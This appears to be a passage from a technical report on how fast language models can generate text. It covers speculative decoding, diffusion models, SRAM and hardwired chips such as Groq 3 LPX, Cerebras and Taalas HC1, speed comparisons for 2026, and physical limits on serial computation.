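All these gains depend on spare arithmetic capacity. With one user, memory limits the speed, so checking four guesses takes hardly any extra time. If the model runs across several chips, each set of exchanges between them also covers several tokens instead of one. According to Epoch AI, speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost in these conditions.

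A large batch uses up the spare arithmetic capacity. On an H100 with 4-bit weights, the earlier figures put the arithmetic limit at about 148 tokens per pass. Ordinary decoding reaches that limit with 148 users. With four guesses, each user adds five tokens to every pass, so 30 users are enough. Once arithmetic is the limit, the system processes five tokens for every 3.36 it produces at an acceptance rate of 0.8, so it runs at 67% of its ordinary speed, or 46% at an acceptance rate of 0.6.

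Measured gains shrink in the same way, though how quickly depends on the set-up:

| Test | Speed-up with one request | Speed-up with a larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: EAGLE, 3 guesses, mathematics | 1.73 | 1.21 at 128 requests |
| *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*: EAGLE-3.1, mathematics | 2.05 | 1.12 at 16 requests |
| *AgentSpec*: EAGLE-3, coding agents | over 2.5 | below 1 above 32 requests |

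The gain in *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) shrank at much smaller batches than the gain with three guesses, probably because the paper allowed 48 drafted tokens per round. *AgentSpec* (2026) found that speculative decoding made coding agents slower than ordinary decoding once the batch exceeded 32.

Liu and colleagues compared three guesses in a row with a tree of 21 guesses, which included several alternatives for each position. For one user on Qwen3-8B, the tree raised the speed-up on mathematics problems from 1.65 to 1.85. But fewer than a tenth of the tree's guesses passed. At 64 requests, the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every task they tried, while three guesses in a row still gave a gain.

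In a live service, the batch size depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. Kong (2026) modeled this in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, and the model matched measured delays on vLLM, including the smaller gains under heavy load. Speculative decoding can therefore speed up the same service a lot at quiet hours but very little at busy ones.

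### How far better guessing could go

*Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (Pankratov and Alistarh, 2025) describes speculative decoding as a standard technique for widely used large models. Published speeds such as GPT-6 Astra's 45 tokens per second may therefore already include some of its benefit, so multiplying them by 2.8 would be a mistake. Pankratov and Alistarh worked out how many tokens per pass an ideal drafter could achieve.

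An idealized drafter takes no time and has access to the large model's exact probabilities. It can propose a tree of up to *P* tokens, which the large model checks in one pass that takes a fixed amount of time. The best tree consists of the *P* most probable continuations.

To find out how deep this tree goes, they treat it as a branching random walk, a process in which each point has several offspring at random distances from it. Here the distance is −ln of a token's probability, so improbable tokens are further away. Along the text that the model actually writes, each token adds an average distance of *μ*, the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is low when the next token is easy to predict. The number of continuations within a distance *t* grows in proportion to *e*ᵗ, so a tree of *P* tokens reaches a distance of about ln *P*. Dividing by the average distance per token gives

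expected tokens per pass ≈ ln P / μ.

This is an approximation for large *P*. The bound that they prove for smaller trees is looser:

expected tokens per pass ≤ A × ln((P − B)/A) + A + B,

where A = (μ + μ₂)/μ², B = 1 − 1/μ, and μ₂ is the average squared distance per token. The table applies both formulas to a tree of 60 tokens, using their measurements of entropy averaged over five kinds of task.

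| Model | Entropy (*μ*) | ln *P* / *μ* | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.683 | 6.0 | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.319 | 12.8 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.153 | 26.8 | 37 |

The proven bound is far above what current systems achieve, but the approximation suggests that extra hardware would help less than the bound allows. For the smaller Llama model, each doubling of the tree adds only one token per pass (ln 2 ÷ 0.683), so sixty times as much checking would raise the output from 6 tokens per pass to 12. For the larger Llama model, whose next token is much easier to predict, each doubling adds 4.5.

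EAGLE-3 falls short of the theoretical figure by about a factor of two, which Pankratov and Alistarh attribute to the drafter's imperfect guesses. A better drafter could close some of that gap, though the estimate ignores error terms that may be large at this tree size.

The bound also assumes that how predictable one token is doesn't depend on the tokens before it, which they themselves call unreasonable for language. Real text has long easy stretches, such as a repeated equation, where a drafter could get much further than the average suggests. The bound does not apply if the large model always picks its most probable token, because a perfect drafter could then predict the whole text, and only the number of tokens the model can check at once would limit how many it produces per step.

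### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of random or blank tokens and revises many of them in each pass until the text settles. Each token can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The bound above doesn't apply to diffusion models, because their output doesn't have to match what a large model would have written one token at a time, as it does in speculative decoding.

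Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with about 25 billion weights. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the retrained model writes each block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or around 20 tokens per pass, compared with 3 to 6 for the best speculative decoding. It still writes the blocks in order.

A pass takes longer than usual, partly because the chip reads about 84 different experts in each mixture-of-experts layer for 256 tokens, instead of 8 for one token. On one H100 with a single user, a pass takes 13.6 milliseconds for DiffusionGemma and 4.9 for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma's passes take 2.8 times as long but produce 20 times as many tokens, so it is about seven times as fast.

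The disadvantage is that the model chooses many tokens at once, each independently of the others. If a sentence could end equally well in "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model may write "New Angeles". Later passes can repair such mistakes, but each pass takes time.

The table lists the speeds Google's researchers report alongside scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2026), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). All the models, except possibly Nemotron, could reason before answering.

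| Model | Tokens per second | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with multi-token prediction | 303 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | 204 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 |
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion | 1,479 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 600 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 375 | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 49 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 |

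(The last three are diffusion models from other developers. The speeds aren't strictly comparable, because LLaDA ran on eight newer chips and the researchers timed Mercury 2 through its public service.)

DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, which helps separate the effect of retraining from the effect of writing in parallel. On the mathematics test, retraining lowered the score by 4 points and writing in parallel lowered it by another 15. In programming, retraining lowered the score by nearly 6 points and writing in parallel by only about 2. On easy school mathematics, the diffusion model scored 96.3 and the original Gemma 96.7. Writing in parallel seems to lower scores most on hard problems with long chains of dependent steps, which are also the problems for which a researcher would most want a faster model. These results come from only one model, though. Mercury 2 did better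 than Gemma 4 on two of the three tests at twice the speed, but its developer, Inception, hasn't published its size, so it may simply be a larger model.

A diffusion model runs faster when its operator allows fewer passes. *UNIFUSION* (2026) converted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a diffusion model and timed it on texts of 512 tokens. It was 17 times as fast as the original with 16 passes, about 4 times as fast with 64, and 6% faster with 256.

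*PreDiff-LM* (2026) measured how using fewer passes affects text quality. It used perplexity, which is how badly a text fits a language model's predictions (lower is better). With 8 passes for 256 tokens, its diffusion model generated 1,800 tokens per second with a perplexity of 35.4, while an ordinary model with speculative decoding generated 1,850 with a perplexity of 28.9. With 64 passes, the diffusion model's perplexity improved to 27.5, but at 32 passes it was already slower than the ordinary model without speculative decoding.

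Like speculative decoding, diffusion uses the chip's spare arithmetic capacity, so it loses its advantage when many people share the chip. In Google's tests, the ordinary Gemma 4 began to produce more total text than the diffusion version at around 32 simultaneous requests.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by having a diffusion model draft tokens for an ordinary model to check. The text keeps the ordinary model's quality unless the developer loosens the rule for accepting drafted tokens. *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) examines such systems, in which using fewer diffusion passes makes drafting faster but the drafts worse.

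### Speeds published without quality

*Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends plotting quality against speed, because a single speed figure for a diffusion model is not very informative. Reported speeds for Mercury 2 also vary. Inception claims 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Google's researchers measured 600, and Artificial Analysis lists 338, apparently under its newer definition of speed, which includes the initial wait.

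Celeris-1, a proprietary model released in July 2026, has some of the highest speeds on Artificial Analysis's site. In October, the site's Japanese page *Celeris-1 APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* listed it at 1,521 tokens per second. The later listing, *Celeris-1*, appears to give 720. The new definition alone could account for this drop. At the October speed, a 1,000-token reply takes 0.66 seconds to write, and adding the model's initial wait of 0.73 seconds lowers the rate to about 720.

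Neither figure measures how well the model thinks at that speed. Celeris-1 answers without reasoning tokens, and Artificial Analysis shows no score for it on the current version of its Intelligence Index.

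## Chips built for fast generation and the speeds they reach

Some companies build chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor itself, instead of in HBM beside it. These chips generate hundreds or thousands of tokens per second for a single user, while the best models run at around 50 on standard services. But SRAM takes up much more silicon per byte than HBM, so a model that would fit on one ordinary AI chip may need dozens of these.

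Nvidia sells both kinds. Its LP30 has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which it can read at 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. Its Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 576 times as much. 3DTested's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform* gives the Rubin chip's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, the figure Nvidia listed before lowering it to 19.2 in September 2026. An LP30 can read its whole memory in 3.3 microseconds, while a Rubin chip takes 13 milliseconds at the original bandwidth and 15 at the revised one. If a model fills the memory and all its weights must be read for each token, the maximum speed is 300,000 tokens per second on LP30s and 67 to 76 on Rubin chips.

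Operators of HBM chips can exceed that limit by splitting a model across many chips, or by running a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* describes a server with eight Blackwell chips that generated over 1,000 tokens per second for one user. The server ran Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, and used speculative decoding.

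### Groq 3 LPX

The LP30 comes from Groq, a chip startup. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its engineers in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. In August 2026, Nvidia announced full production of Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LP30s. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the rack's total memory as 128 gigabytes and its combined bandwidth as 40 petabytes (40 million gigabytes) per second. Data takes 350 nanoseconds to travel between chips.

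Nvidia demonstrated the rack with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 31 gigabytes, or the memory of about 62 chips. If it has the bandwidth of the whole rack, the ceiling is

40,000,000 GB per second ÷ 31 GB = 1.3 million tokens per second.

Artificial Analysis measured 3,431, which is less than 0.3% of the ceiling. At that speed, each token takes 291 microseconds. Reading the weights accounts for only 0.8 microseconds of this, and the arithmetic for even less:

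62 billion operations ÷ 315,000 trillion per second = 0.2 microseconds

Prompt length made almost no difference either. According to Nvidia, the median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000. If reading stored data were the main limit, generation should have been noticeably slower with the longer context.

### Where the time goes

Nvidia's explanation is that at high speeds, the fixed cost of coordinating chips can exceed the time they save by sharing the work. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, writes the time for one transfer as

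transfer time = A + N/B,

where *A* is the delay before the first bit arrives, *N* is the amount of data and *B* is the bandwidth of the link. The LP30 handles data in pieces of 320 bytes, and each of its links carries 112 gigabits per second. Sending one piece over one link takes 23 nanoseconds, compared with a delay of 350. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore shorten the transfer by only about 3%.

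These delays add up because the exchanges have to happen in order. If the model has 60 layers, which is typical for its size, and two exchanges per layer, each token requires 120 exchanges. Even with a single 350-nanosecond transfer per exchange, they would take 42 microseconds and limit the speed to about 24,000 tokens per second. An exchange among dozens of chips usually needs more than one transfer, because some results have to travel through other chips. The measured 291 microseconds per token would leave 2.4 microseconds for each exchange and the arithmetic around it, or the time of about seven transfers. This rough estimate shows how a system with enough bandwidth for 1.3 million tokens per second could reach only a few thousand.

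Slower coordination between chips would cancel most of the advantage of SRAM. Epoch AI gives 30 microseconds for a standard all-reduce on eight H100s. At that speed, 120 exchanges per token would take 3.6 milliseconds, limiting the same model to about 280 tokens per second, however fast its memory.

Nvidia reduces the delay by scheduling every transfer before the model runs. On many systems, one chip requests data, another signals that the data is ready, and the transfer may then have to wait for a free link. The LPX's compiler, which translates the model into instructions for the chips, instead sets the clock cycle in which each piece of data leaves one chip and the cycle in which another chip uses it. To keep timing predictable, the LP30 leaves out features such as caches that the hardware manages itself.

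The chips also begin sending results before they finish a calculation. Once an LP30 has computed 320 bytes of a matrix multiplication's result, it sends them while it computes the next piece. This reduces the delay from sending data, but a later step that needs the complete result still has to wait for the last piece.

### Three speeds for the same model

Nvidia also reports higher speeds for Gemma 4 31B on the LPX. On SPEED-Bench, a coding benchmark, the median was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran at more than 5,500. In an on-stage demonstration, the rack reached 10,996 tokens per second, which Nvidia's presenter described as self-reported.

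The differences suggest that the system used speculative decoding, at least in the faster tests. Ordinary decoding takes as long for a token of code as for a token of prose, but speculative decoding is faster on code because the drafter guesses predictable text more successfully. At 10,996 tokens per second, each token takes 91 microseconds. If the system produced only one token per pass, each of the 120 exchanges, including the arithmetic between them, would have had to fit in the time of about two transfers.

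Artificial Analysis's result is the best guide to the hardware, but the test conditions were favourable. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia provided a private system for the test, while the competing speeds came from public services. Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another, so the rack handled only one at a time. The fastest public service reached 870 tokens per second with the same model, but it may have been serving many customers. Nvidia's fourfold lead could shrink under the same load.

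### A chip the size of a wafer

Cerebras, another chip company, avoids many of the links between chips by making one enormous chip. Manufacturers normally print many processors on a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres across, and cut them apart, but Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. AI Central's *Cerebras* explains that earlier attempts failed because every wafer has defects. A manufacturer can throw away a faulty small chip, but not a whole wafer, so Cerebras includes spare circuits and routes the work around the faulty ones.

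The company's third-generation wafer-scale chip has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, the same amount of SRAM as 88 LP30s. At one byte per weight, Gemma 4 31B would fit on one chip, and a model with a trillion weights would need 23.

In that case, Cerebras arranges the wafers in a pipeline, with some of the model's layers on each. A pipeline doesn't shorten the time it takes to read the weights for one token, but SRAM is so fast that this hardly matters. At the 43 petabytes per second that Cerebras gives for its newer CS4 system, reading a trillion bytes takes 23 microseconds. At a tenth of that bandwidth, it would take 0.23 milliseconds.

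OpenAI began using Cerebras hardware in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that writes over 1,000 tokens per second. According to AI Central, this was the first time OpenAI had run a product on chips that weren't Nvidia's.

In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a much more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same company's hardware. Sol was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Its Ultrafast tier writes up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard tier, and these figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. At that top speed, Sol writes about 140 times as fast as an average adult reads. Its gain on whole tasks is smaller than its gain in tokens per second.

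At that speed, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, much longer than a wafer-scale system would need just to read a trillion weights. OpenAI doesn't publish Sol's size, and neither company explains where the rest of the time goes. Some probably goes to steps that must happen in order within each layer, and some to passing results between wafers.

Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, claims that the extra speed doesn't reduce quality. This is plausible, since keeping weights in SRAM doesn't change the calculation. The claim is harder to make when the speed comes from a smaller model or fewer bits per weight. But 750 is a maximum that the companies themselves report, and OpenAI offers the tier only as a limited preview to selected customers.

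### One model per chip

Taalas, a Toronto startup, goes further and builds the weights permanently into the circuit when the chip is made. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes Taalas's first chip, the HC1, which runs only Llama 3.1 8B. According to Taalas, a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them, so the chip never has to fetch a weight. It still has some SRAM for data that changes, mainly the KV cache.

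In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's co-founder, Bajic, puts the HC1's speed at 17,000 tokens per second for one user. That is 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. The whole model fits on one chip, so it spends no time exchanging data with other chips.

heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* noted that no independent benchmark had confirmed this figure, but its own trial of Taalas's chatbot reached almost 16,000. It listed much lower speeds for the same model on other hardware: 1,936 tokens per second on Cerebras, 609 on Groq and about 230 on Nvidia's H200.

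The HC1 generates about 12,750 words per second running Llama 3.1 8B, nearly 13,000 times as fast as someone typing one word per second. That is a little over 1% of the old prediction of a millionfold speedup. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and is poorly suited to difficult research.

The HC1 can't run any other model. Customers can change the context length and add LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, but they can't change the original weights. Taalas also compressed many of those weights to 3 bits each and the rest to 6, which made the model somewhat worse. Its next generation, the HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format.

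Taalas hardwires the model into the chip, so each new model requires a new chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's 100-plus layers of circuitry change for each new model, and that Taalas needs about two months to adapt the design. That is fast for a chip, but new models can come out sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three weeks after it previewed Sol Ultrafast, so a chip with Sol's weights might have been out of date before it was finished.

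Model size is another obstacle, because the HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion and would need about 34 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* cites a simulation in which a group of Taalas chips runs R1 at about 12,000 tokens per second for one user. That would be very fast for a model of this size, but a simulation can easily underestimate the delays between chips. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and plans to use Taalas's chips alongside ordinary AI processors.

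### Speeds in 2026

The table compares standard services with fast ones. Speeds that Artificial Analysis measured before November 2026 exclude the initial wait, and some of the other speeds are company claims, so small differences mean little. The sources include *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* and *Groq*, both from Artificial Analysis. *Groq* covers the models on Groq's own cloud service. Another source, MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), republishes Artificial Analysis's figures from June.

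| Type | Model and service | Weights | Tokens per second | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, standard | GPT-6 Astra | unpublished | 45 | Artificial Analysis, public service, includes initial wait |
| Frontier, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | unpublished | about 54 | implied by OpenAI's claims for Ultrafast |
| Frontier, standard | Grok 4.6 | unpublished | 58 | Artificial Analysis, medium effort |
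| Frontier, fast | Claude Opus 4.8, Fast mode | unpublished | about 150 | implied by Er's comparison with Ultrafast |
| Frontier, fast | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | unpublished | up to 750 | claim by OpenAI, limited preview |
| Smaller model | Gemma 4 31B, standard | 31 billion | 35 | Artificial Analysis |
| Smaller model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | unpublished | 222 | MEO Advisors, June median |
| Smaller model, special chip | Llama 3.1 8B on Groq's service | 8 billion | 645 | Artificial Analysis |
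| Smaller model, special chip | gpt-oss-20b on Groq's service | 20 billion | 891 | Artificial Analysis, low effort |
| Smaller model, special chip | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | unpublished | over 1,000 | company claim, reported by AI Central |
| Smaller model, special chip | Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 31 billion | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis via Nvidia, private system, one request at a time |
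| Smaller model, special chip | Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 31 billion | 10,996 | claim by Nvidia, reported by Tom's Hardware |
| Fixed weights | Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 | 8 billion | 17,000 | claim by Taalas; heise online reached almost 16,000 |

A model's size is a poor guide to its speed. Gemma 4 31B writes 35 tokens per second on a standard service, which is slower than Astra, and 98 times as many on the LPX. To cut costs, a provider can put many users in one batch, which can make even a small model slow.

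Standard speeds for the best models have changed much less than record speeds. Astra and Grok 4.6 still run at 30 to 60 tokens per second, the range the software developer Alderson remembers for earlier frontier models. He writes that things have since become much faster, which is true of some open models. GLM 5.2, for example, runs at up to 129 tokens per second, though its slowest provider runs it at less than 30.

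The record for fast services has risen since early 2024, when Groq (2024) announced that Artificial Analysis had measured its service at 241 tokens per second with the 2023 model Llama 2 70B. That was more than double the speed of any other provider. The LPX's 3,431 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B is 14 times as fast, though part of the gain comes from using a model less than half the size.

### The cost in chips

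A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would fill 2,000 LP30s, or about eight LPX racks. Four Rubin chips have enough HBM for the same weights. A mixture-of-experts model has the same problem, because the system still has to store every expert. DeepSeek-R1 with 4-bit weights would occupy about 670 LP30s, while the weights that any one token uses would fit on 37.

Serving a single user leaves almost all of this hardware idle. In the Gemma test, the rack needed 0.2 of every 291 microseconds for arithmetic, or less than 0.1% of the time. Speculative decoding would add some work, but even ten times as much would keep the arithmetic units busy for less than 1% of the time. Writing a million tokens for one user at 3,431 per second takes 291 seconds and, if the model occupies the whole rack, uses

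256 chips × 291 seconds = 20.7 chip-hours.

This would cost $41 at $2 per chip-hour, the rent Epoch AI assumed for an H100. The real rent of an LP30 may be quite different, but an operator would clearly want more than one user to share the cost.

The KV cache limits how many users the rack can serve, because it also takes up SRAM. A 70-billion-weight Llama model at one byte per weight would leave 58 of the rack's 128 gigabytes free. By Patel and Singh's figures, that is enough for 44 users with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, but only one with a context of 128,000. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has about 20,700 gigabytes of HBM and could hold the same model with about 480 of the 128,000-token contexts. Many research tasks involve long contexts, since an agent's earlier steps and the files it has read stay in the context.

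Nvidia therefore expects customers to use the LPX together with Rubin chips. In the simplest arrangement, the Rubin chips process the prompt and the LPX generates the output, but the cache still has to fit in the LPX's SRAM during decoding. Another arrangement keeps the cache in the HBM of the Rubin chips, which also compute the attention, while the LPX computes the feed-forward part of each layer. This makes room for more users, but the racks have to exchange results many times per token. The LPX can also run a small draft model while a large model on the Rubin chips checks its output, so only draft tokens and corrections have to pass between the racks.

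Nvidia projects that a combined system could serve a model of 2 trillion weights, with 400,000 tokens of context, at about 400 tokens per second per user. Nvidia says that at that speed the system would produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier GB200 racks, and it puts the gain over Rubin chips alone at three to five times. The projected 400 tokens per second is about an eighth of the speed in the Gemma benchmark, but it is a better guide to what large models might reach on this hardware.

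Cerebras has similar limits. A pipeline of 23 wafers can work on 23 users' tokens at once, but with only one user, 22 wafers would be idle at any moment. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028, for about $10 billion. If each wafer uses 15 kilowatts, the figure heise online gives, that could power at most 50,000 wafers. If each wafer processed one token at a time, they could serve 50,000 users at once, whatever the size of the model. Wafers can also process several users' tokens together, so the real number could be much higher, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

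### What customers pay

OpenAI announced Ultrafast without a price. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says that capacity is limited and that the company will choose customers partly by how well their work suits the service.

Prism Specs reports that an earlier fast tier, Fast mode for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding product Codex, was 1.5 times as fast as the standard mode and cost 2.5 times as much. Under Epoch AI's cube rule, customers would pay 3.4 times as much for that speed-up. The same rule would make Ultrafast tokens worth more than 2,700 times the standard price, so it evidently doesn't hold for speed-ups this large. Alderson calls the prices of OpenAI's and Anthropic's fast tiers "eye watering" and hasn't met anyone who uses them for everyday work.

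A laboratory can already get thousands of tokens per second at a low price if a model with 8 or 20 billion weights is good enough for the task. Groq charges about $0.10 per million tokens for gpt-oss-20b, averaged over input and output, at nearly 900 tokens per second. For Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1, The Kaitchup gives a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens, compared with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged in February 2026.

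## Physical limits on serial computation

Heat limits clock rates to a few gigahertz in practice, and AI chips are already close to that limit. The other limits are much further away. A machine with a separate circuit for every weight, running a 100-layer model, might write about 80,000 tokens per second, nearly 2,000 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. The limits from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics are too remote to influence the design of today's chips.

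### Why clock rates stopped rising

Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have produced too much heat in too small an area for ordinary cooling (Markov 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). The industry had forecast 10 gigahertz for a generation of chips that ended up running at 3 to 4.

A chip's power consumption grows in proportion to

clock rate × voltage².

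For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so chips could hold more transistors and run them faster without giving off more heat per square centimetre. This stopped working when the insulating layer in each transistor was only a few atoms thick. Current leaked through it, and engineers couldn't lower the voltage much further.

A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If the two rise in proportion, doubling the clock rate takes eight times the power. Two processors at half the clock rate and half the voltage do as much work as one at full speed, for a quarter of the power. Manufacturers therefore put more processors on each chip instead of speeding up each one, which raised throughput but not serial speed.

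AI chips have followed the same pattern. Nvidia's A100 (2020) runs at 1.41 gigahertz and its H100 (2022) at 1.755. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, runs at 1.70 in the company's labs, and Tom's Hardware reports a plan to raise this to 1.80. Some other processors run at up to 6 gigahertz, so a faster clock could speed up the arithmetic in AI chips about 3.5 times. If voltage rose in proportion, this speedup would take 43 times the power, or 30 kilowatts for a chip that now uses 700 watts.

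One reader of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that a processor gives off about 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain, and concluded that silicon could do the brain's computations far faster. This assumes that silicon needs no more energy per step than a brain. By Erdil's figures, an H100 draws 35 times as much power as a brain for the same number of operations, which would reduce the factor of 100,000 to about 3,000. The estimate also treats the processor as a slice one millimetre thick, and a solid block of such slices would be very hard to cool.

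### Wires and the speed of light

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. During one tick of Jalapeño's clock, it covers about 18 centimetres.

Signals in ordinary chip wires are much slower. A longer wire has more electrical resistance and must store more charge before its voltage changes, so the delay grows with the square of its length. A wire ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to carry a signal. UT Austin's *Lecture 4 (9/9/2009) — Locality + Cache Aware* (2009) explains that the usual remedy is to place amplifiers called repeaters along the wire. The delay then grows only in proportion to length, but the repeaters use a lot of power. By Markov's count, repeaters made up 50 to 80% of all the gates in high-performance chips.

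Thick wires carry signals faster than thin ones. In *Near Speed-of-Light On-Chip Electrical Interconnect*, Chang, Yue and Wong sent a signal along a 20-millimetre wire on a chip in 278 picoseconds, about a quarter of the speed of light in a vacuum. At that speed, a signal could cross any ordinary chip within one tick of a 1.7-gigahertz clock. But thick wires take up room, and a chip needs billions of connections. Markov notes that metal wires can be fast or densely packed, but not both. Since about 2000, wires rather than gates have caused most of the delay in chips, and in a fast processor one tick is far too short for a signal to cross the whole chip.

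The electronics delay communication between chips much more than the speed of light does. Data takes 350 nanoseconds to travel between chips in Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack, long enough for light to cover 105 metres. Gemma 4 31B requires roughly 120 exchanges per token. Even if each had to cross one metre, light would take only 0.4 microseconds to cover the total distance, about 1/700 of the measured time per token.

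### Erdil's square kilometres of silicon

Light delay becomes serious if the machine is big enough. In the exchange about dedicated hardware, Erdil considered a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers. An H100 has about 564,000 on roughly 1,000 square millimetres, so the chip would need about 2 billion times that area, or 2 square kilometres. If one clock paced the whole chip, a signal would have to cross about a kilometre on every tick:

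300,000,000 metres per second ÷ 1,000 metres = 300,000 ticks per second

At 300 kilohertz, the chip would be 300 times as fast as a brain that runs at 1 kilohertz, far short of the millionfold speed-up the engineer claimed. If each tick needed several crossings, the chip would be slower still.

The engineer's machine of many linked chips wouldn't need one clock shared by all of them. The design has about 10,000 dies (separate pieces of silicon), with a cluster of dies for each layer. That is too few for 10¹⁵ multipliers, because each die would need as many multipliers as 177,000 H100s.

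Dividing the machine into layers does help. With 100 layers, each takes up a hundredth of the area and is a tenth as wide, so signals within a layer travel about 100 metres instead of a kilometre. This allows 3 million steps per second, or 3,000 times the brain's rate. Another reader suggested keeping the clock fast and letting distant signals take many ticks. Erdil correctly answered that the delay per token would be about the same. A result that depends on a distant signal can't be ready before the signal arrives.

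Stacking the silicon would shorten the distances further. Erdil noted that a machine with such a slow clock might give off little enough heat to allow this. Two square kilometres of silicon in slices a millimetre thick would stack into a cube about 13 metres wide, which light crosses in 42 nanoseconds.

These distances depend on the size of an H100's multipliers, which can multiply any two numbers. A circuit that always multiplies by the same number can be much smaller. Taalas fits all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B on its HC1, a chip of 815 square millimetres. At that density, a trillion weights would take up 0.1 square metres, and light could cross a square of that size in about a nanosecond. Taalas's design may not be able to use all its circuits at once, but it shows that a model can be hardwired without covering square kilometres.

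### The shortest time for one token

A machine with dedicated circuits would never have to fetch a weight, so the time per token would depend on how many operations have to happen in sequence. A rough floor is

100 layers × 6 multiplications × 20 nanoseconds = 12 microseconds,

or about 83,000 tokens per second. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Layers.** One hundred is Erdil's round number for a large model. Llama 405B has 126 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32.
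- **Dependent matrix multiplications per layer.** The model computes queries, keys and values (which it can do side by side), compares the query with the keys, combines the values, and mixes the results. The feed-forward network then adds two more, for a total of six.
- **Time per multiplication.** With a multiplier for every weight, all the products are ready after one step, and the machine can add them up in pairs. For 16,384 products this takes 14 more steps, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Fifteen steps at 1.7 gigahertz take 9 nanoseconds, which leaves 11 for signals to travel. In that time a signal could cover 3.3 metres at the speed of light, or 80 centimetres at the speed of Chang's wire.
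- **Everything else.** The estimate leaves out the smaller operations between multiplications, the choice of the next token and any delay in reading the KV cache. It also assumes one token per pass, so speculative decoding could raise the speed.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column divides the result by the average reading speed of 5.3 tokens per second.

| Assumption changed | Time per token | Tokens per second | Ratio to human reading |
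|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 µs | 83,000 | 16,000 |
| 32 layers | 3.8 µs | 260,000 | 49,000 |
| 126 layers | 15 µs | 66,000 | 12,000 |
| 4 multiplications in sequence per layer | 8 µs | 125,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 ns per multiplication | 3 µs | 333,000 | 63,000 |
| 100 ns per multiplication | 60 µs | 17,000 | 3,100 |
| 306 ns per multiplication | 184 µs | 5,400 | 1,000 |

Four sequential multiplications would be enough if the feed-forward network ran in parallel with attention, as in Google's PaLM. Completing each multiplication in five nanoseconds would require a 3-gigahertz clock and leave no time for signals to travel.

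The figure of 306 nanoseconds per multiplication comes from the HC1, the closest thing to such a machine that anyone has built. At the 17,000 tokens per second that Taalas claims, the HC1 spends 59 microseconds per token on 192 sequential multiplications. Even this chip, the fastest of 2026, therefore takes 15 times as long as the estimated minimum for its model. With the same time per multiplication, a 100-layer model would write 5,400 tokens per second, if splitting it across chips added no delay.

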